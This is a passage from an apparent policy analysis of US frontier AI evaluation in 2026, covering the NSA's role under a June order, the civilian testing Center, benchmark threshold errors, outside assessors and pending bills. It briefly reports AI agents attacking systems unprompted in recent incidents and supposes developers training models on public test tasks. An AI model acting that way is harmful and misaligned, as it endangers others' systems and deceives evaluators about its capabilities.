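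But the NSA also breaks into other countries' computers, and it can use an unknown flaw for that purpose as long as nobody fixes it. Under the framework, it may have a powerful flaw-finding model for up to 30 days before any bank or hospital does. The June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury and run with the NSA's help, to check newly found flaws and coordinate repairs. However, the published order does not require the NSA to pass on every flaw it finds while testing a company's model. The secret framework may contain such a rule. If it does, publishing that rule would reassure people and do little harm.

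### The case for a civilian tester

Most people who have to decide whether to use a model cannot use a classified score. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter that Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent to Kratsios and Cairncross on 30 June. Budd argued that the Center's published findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open results help other researchers build better tests. Publication also lets outsiders check the methods, such as the weighting behind the Center's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

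Companies may also find a civilian laboratory easier to work with. OpenAI called for a stronger Center in early June, shortly before news of the halt. A developer can more easily tell customers in Europe or India that a measurement laboratory has tested its model than that an American intelligence agency had the model first, particularly since the NSA may lawfully spy on those customers.

The June order also covers only hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, but was poor at breaking into computers, would fall below the threshold. The benchmark measures hacking skill, which indicates how much damage an AI agent could do, but not how likely it is to attack systems without being asked, as agents did in several of the year's most alarming incidents. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems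 human values, towards AI security. The Center's remaining work on biology and chemistry is therefore more important than it was when the 2024 plan assigned most other risks to an agency.

Budd wants both agencies to do the work and calls the NSA's expertise "world-class". This arrangement seems best and is roughly what Biden's 2024 memorandum provided for. The two agencies could also compare results. If a model did far better on the Center's public hacking tasks than on the NSA's secret ones, its developer might have trained it on the public tasks.

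The Center's ties to the White House weaken the argument for a civilian tester. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could easily happen. But a civilian laboratory is valuable mainly because people can believe its results, and they will have less reason to believe them if White House officials decide which ones to release.

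### Setting the threshold and applying it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch errors. Honest errors are quite likely in any such test. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 20. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent should fall short, but it would reach 20 by luck nearly one time in three. A model with a true rate of 55 per cent should be covered, but it would miss the threshold about one time in five. In the first case the developer might lose a month to an unnecessary review, and in the second a dangerous model might be released without the extra review. More tasks and repeated runs would reduce these errors, but outsiders cannot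 tell whether the NSA uses them.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are private organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements that restrict their other work. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has relevant experience because it helped run IARPA's TrojAI tests. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

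The centres on this list would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They work largely for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and one of them has long done research for the NSA. They would probably be good at finding faulty test questions, but it would be harder for them to tell an important sponsor that its threshold was set at the wrong level. An Energy Department laboratory might be better placed to do that, since it has cleared staff and answers to a different Secretary.

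Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. This should be easier because it requires no secret information. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, so a bank that doesn't get it can reasonably ask why a competitor did.

Private auditors are another possibility, and the Super Intelligence Force's December deadline makes them more pressing. Auditors chosen by the developers they audit have a reason to be lenient. With only about five frontier developers, an auditor that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with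 so few developers, having the government run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from scratch.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes giving the Commerce Department a new federally funded centre that could compete with AI companies for staff better than an ordinary government office can. The new centre would address the Center's staff shortage more directly than moving its existing staff to the White House.

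### Bills in Congress

On the day Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose section 102 would give the Center a basis in law (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). A bill on Rep. Ted Lieu's website has a similar section, which would amend the 2020 Act that sets out NIST's AI duties. Either bill would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the Center by announcement, but the Center's results would be safer if the law also required it to publish them, with exceptions for secrets.

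The Obernolte–Trahan draft includes a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

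In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of verifiers. House committees cleared 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

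By early December, members of Congress had gone further by proposing a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare three such proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft | Legal basis for the Center; voluntary testing |
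| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Bill, not passed | Commerce regulator can block models; no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Bill, not passed | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for some harm |

None of the last three proposals would override stronger state laws, so they avoid Bullock's main objection. But this Congress ends in early January 2027, and any proposal that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

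Any of the three would change the division of labour more than putting the Center in law would. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have made the Energy Department the gatekeeper, and in June 2026 Trump gave the NSA the main say over which models need special attention. These proposals would give the decision to a civilian department. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would at least do so under a public law that Congress could amend and courts could interpret.

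The regulator would still need the NSA. If secret tests showed that a model could hack into power stations, the regulator might want to block the model but be unable to tell the developer exactly why. Congress could require the NSA to give the regulator an unclassified summary, and let a judge or an outside assessor with a clearance see the rest. Courts already handle some secret evidence this way.

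Congress would also have to decide what to do with the Center. If the Center became part of the regulator, it could require access to models, and its results would have consequences. But it would lose the advantage that it cannot punish companies that show it their problems. Leaving it at NIST would preserve that advantage only in part, since the regulator would belong to the same department. Congress could give the regulator the results of compulsory tests, and extend to whatever companies volunteered for joint research the protection it gave in 2014 to information shared with NIST about cyber risks.
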